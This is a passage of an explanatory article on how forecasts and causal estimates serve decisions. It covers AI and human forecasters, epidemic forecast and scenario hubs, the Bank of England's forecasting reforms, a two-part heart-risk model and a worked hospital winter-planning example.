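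| Scenarios | What might we face under these assumptions? | Stated assumptions and usually a simulation | Score those that turn out close to reality | Events overtake the assumptions |
| Randomised trials | What does this action do on average? | People or places to assign by lot | Repeat the trial elsewhere | Too small, too slow, or unlike the place of use |

The first three tools are for umbrella decisions, and their forecasts can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although those on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

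Trials and simulations work well together. A trial measures the effect of one version of an action in one place, and a simulation can extend that result to a larger programme if the simulation's causal assumptions hold.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions about future events. ForecastBench continually tests both, using questions from data series and prediction platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

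The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute also accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

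Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the problem because people and programs answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August 2026.

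An AI forecaster is most useful where there is no market to consult. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of 527 entrants, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten that price by August 2026, and 442 had done worse. Where a well-traded market exists, a decision-maker can therefore use its price as the forecast. But most questions that matter to a hospital or a ministry have no market, and an AI system can answer hundreds of them in an afternoon.

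Skill on ordinary questions doesn't necessarily carry over to unusual ones. Top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one.

AI models also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts Alexander consulted a year later thought the models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they had no new measurements.

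Alexander describes a way to turn conditional forecasts into causal ones. To estimate whether an election result would hurt the economy, a system can forecast the economy under each possible result, and repeat this for every combination of other circumstances, such as an existing recession or a war. The nurse visits example used the same adjustment. This takes too many forecasts for a prediction market, but not for a machine. The method fails if the list of circumstances leaves out an important confounder. It also fails if the list includes something that the election result would itself change, because holding that fixed hides part of the effect. At least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works.

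### Two kinds of epidemic hub

Epidemiologists have built separate systems for forecasting and for comparing policies. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* tells health departments to keep the two apart. Both systems are hubs, which collect projections from many research teams in a standard format and combine them.

| | US COVID-19 Forecast Hub | US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub |
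|---|---|---|
| Question | What will happen in the next few weeks? | What would happen under these assumptions? |
| Usual horizon | Up to 4 weeks | 3 to 24 months |
| What teams assume about policy and variants | Whatever each team thinks likely | Values that the hub sets for everyone |
| When a projection can be scored | Always, once the data arrive | Only if events resemble the scenario |

The Forecast Hub's main combined forecast is the median of the eligible forecasts, each with equal weight. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) notes that this median isn't always the most accurate on a given date but performs more steadily than the individual models. The hub compares each model with a baseline that repeats the latest observed value. In 2022, Cramer, Ray and colleagues evaluated 27 of the hub's models of Covid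 deaths and found that about two-thirds beat the baseline. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

Hubs score whole ranges as well as single numbers. For a 95% interval, the standard score is

width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

and lower is better. If a hospital admits 130 patients, a forecast of 80 to 120 scores 40 + 400 = 440. A forecast of 60 to 140 scores 80, and one of 0 to 400 scores 400 despite containing the answer. The hub averages such scores over several intervals.

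A system in New Zealand forecasts Covid, influenza and another respiratory virus, RSV, 28 days ahead. Its 95% intervals contained between 97.7% and 99.6% of the later data, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). The intervals were therefore wider than they needed to be, which worsened the scores because the scoring penalizes width. Around the peak of the flu season, when a hospital most needs a precise number, one forecast had very wide intervals and was still somewhat too high.

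*Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* suggests using short-term forecasts for operational planning and for judging how much intervention a disease requires. They are better suited to operational planning. A forecast of 500 admissions shows the size of the problem, but to decide how much to intervene, a health department also needs to know how many of those admissions a vaccination drive would prevent.

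The Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, addresses that kind of question. Each round usually varies two influences on the epidemic. For example, combining high or low vaccination with a mild or severe new variant gives four scenarios. Comparing two that differ only in vaccination gives an estimate of its effect, and the variant's severity can't confound the comparison because the hub has set it to be the same in both. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports that vaccination featured in 11 of the first 16 rounds.

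At most one scenario happens, and often none does. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, found that the scenarios stayed close to events for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them unrealistic. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its intervals contained about as many outcomes as they should. This is a good record for projections so far ahead, but it supports only the projections for scenarios that came close to happening. Estimating the effect of vaccination also requires a projection for a scenario that did not.

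### Forecasts and policy at the Bank of England

Central banks also use different tools for forecasting and for policy analysis. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a "nowcast", a statistical estimate of economic growth in the current quarter that it updates as new data arrive. The nowcast can be accurate without modelling how interest rates affect growth. To estimate what a rate rise would do, the bank can use its separate structural model, whose equations describe how households, firms and the central bank respond to one another. Those estimates are reliable only if the equations still hold after the policy changes, which was Lucas's concern.

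The Bank of England also uses a structural model, called COMPASS, alongside dozens of statistical ones. Its staff and policy committee combine the models' results with judgement. Until recently the Bank used a single published forecast both to predict inflation and to signal its view of interest rates. The forecast assumed that rates would follow the path that financial markets expected. If it showed inflation ending up below the 2% target, readers took this as a hint that the Bank considered that path too high.

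This makes the forecast hard to judge. Suppose markets expect an interest rate of 5%, the Bank forecasts 1.5% inflation on that basis, and the committee then cuts the rate to 4%. If inflation is then 2%, the forecast has missed by half a percentage point, but it may have been right about what would have happened at 5%.

UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the Bank of England's earlier forecasts, and the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but so had those of other central banks. He was more critical of the Bank's forecasting tools, because some software was badly out of date, the main model had serious weaknesses, and staff had worked around its problems with ad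 hoc adjustments.

Bernanke made twelve recommendations to the Bank of England. Several concern its models, such as using better software and regularly reviewing past forecast errors. Others would separate the forecast's two uses, predicting the economy and guiding policy. He advised the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast, drop the fan charts that showed the uncertainty around it, and publish scenarios showing how policy might respond if the economy took another course.

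The Bank has since made more use of scenarios. In late 2024 its committee organised its discussion around three cases for how persistent inflation would be. Its May 2025 report set out two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025 it has also published a short statement of each member's reasoning. Readers can now see which assumptions would change the decision, which a fan chart could not show. But scenarios are harder to score than a central forecast, so the Bank still needs ordinary forecasts to check whether its understanding of inflation is improving.

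### A clinical model with two parts

A doctor and patient discussing heart disease need to know both how likely the patient is to have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years and how much each treatment would lower that risk. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried several models on the records of four million people in the UK. They illustrate the results with Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140.

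An ordinary prediction model put Jane's risk at 17.7% if she took blood-pressure drugs and 15.3% if she didn't. Taking the drugs is a sign of higher risk, but the drugs don't cause heart attacks. Someone whose blood pressure is 140 with treatment would probably have a higher reading without it, and has often been ill for longer.

The researchers then fixed the drugs' effect at the value found in trials. Jane's risk became 12.8% with treatment and 17.3% without, which is sensible for a first visit. But if she takes the drugs and comes back three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the model puts her risk with treatment at 11.1%, because it counts the same benefit twice, once for taking the drugs and again for the lower blood pressure they produced.

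Their final design has two components. The first is an ordinary prediction model, which estimates Jane's risk from her condition at the first visit if she carries on as she is. The second applies causal effects, mostly from trials and reviews, to any change since that visit:

log hazard = baseline prediction + Σ (causal effect × change since the first visit)

The hazard is the rate at which heart attacks and strokes occur. Each extra point of blood pressure raises it by about 2.5%, so a fall of 20 points multiplies the hazard by 1.025⁻²⁰, or about 0.61. Jane's baseline risk of 16.9% then becomes 1 − (1 − 0.169)^0.61, or about 10.7%.

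| What Jane changes | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% |
| Blood pressure down to 130 | 13.5% |
| Blood pressure down to 120 | 10.7% |
| Starts statins | 12.6% |
| Loses 5 points of body mass index through diet | 15.2% |
| Brings every modifiable risk factor to a healthy level | 6.2% |

At later visits the baseline part still uses her original blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, so the model counts each improvement once. Separating the parts also preserves accuracy. When Sperrin and colleagues put the causal effects into a single model, its average calibration error was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for both the two-part model and the ordinary prediction model.

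That figure tests only half of the design. To check predictions under treatment, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to patients, and they used the same causal effects that they had built into the model. A wrong effect would therefore pass the test. They also tried a more independent check, using only patients who had stayed on one course of treatment and giving extra weight to the rare ones. The model then looked poorly calibrated, but the check itself may be at fault, because it relied on few patients and the same approach gave treatment effects in the wrong direction. For now, the advice in Jane's table depends on the quality of the trials behind it and on the assumption that lowering blood pressure by diet does as much good as lowering it by drugs.

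### From question to tool: a hospital in winter

Managers at a hypothetical hospital are planning for January. If beds run short, cancelled operations will cost $1.6 million. A temporary ward would cost $400,000 and prevent that loss. The managers are also considering spending $30,000 on text messages urging older patients to get a flu vaccine.

Extra beds don't affect how many people catch flu, just as an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. (Doctors may admit patients more readily when beds are free, but suppose this effect is small.) Opening the ward is worthwhile if the chance of a shortage is above 400,000/1,600,000, or 25%. The hospital ran short in 6 of the past 20 winters, so simple extrapolation gives a 30% chance, which is high enough to justify opening the ward.

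Before committing in October, the managers should ask when they have to decide. If they can staff the ward at three weeks' notice, they can wait for a four-week forecast in December. If past forecasts of this kind were well calibrated, and put the chance of a shortage at 60% in four winters out of ten and at 10% in the other six, the managers would open the ward only after the higher forecast.

| Plan | Average cost |
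|---|---|
| Never open the ward | $480,000 |
| Open it now | $400,000 |
| Wait for the December forecast | $256,000 |

The managers can then use a scenario to test the plan against something missing from the hospital's records, such as a flu strain that keeps many nurses at home. With fewer nurses, the ward might prevent only part of the loss. After a 60% forecast, it would still be worth opening if it prevented at least 42% of the loss. If the managers doubt that they could staff it well enough for that, they should arrange for agency nurses before relying on the plan.

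The text messages are meant to reduce admissions, and no flu forecast can show whether they work. Comparing patients who got vaccinated with patients who didn't would mislead, since the two groups differ in health and habits. The managers need a trial of similar messages to show how many more people get vaccinated, and a simulation to estimate how far the extra vaccinations would reduce admissions. Suppose they estimate from these that the messages would cut the chance of a shortage by a tenth, from 60% to 54% in a bad winter and from 10% to 9% in a mild one.

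If the hospital had no ward to open, that reduction would save $48,000 on average, more than the messages cost. With the ward available, the managers would open it in a bad winter whether the chance was 60% or 54%, so the messages save money only in mild winters and the average saving falls to $9,600. Sending them makes sense only if the managers value the illness prevented at more than about $20,000, which they may well do.

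The managers will learn almost nothing about the messages' effect from whether beds run short in January. They can get a better estimate for next year by delaying the messages until the end of November for a randomly chosen tenth of patients and comparing vaccination rates in the two groups.
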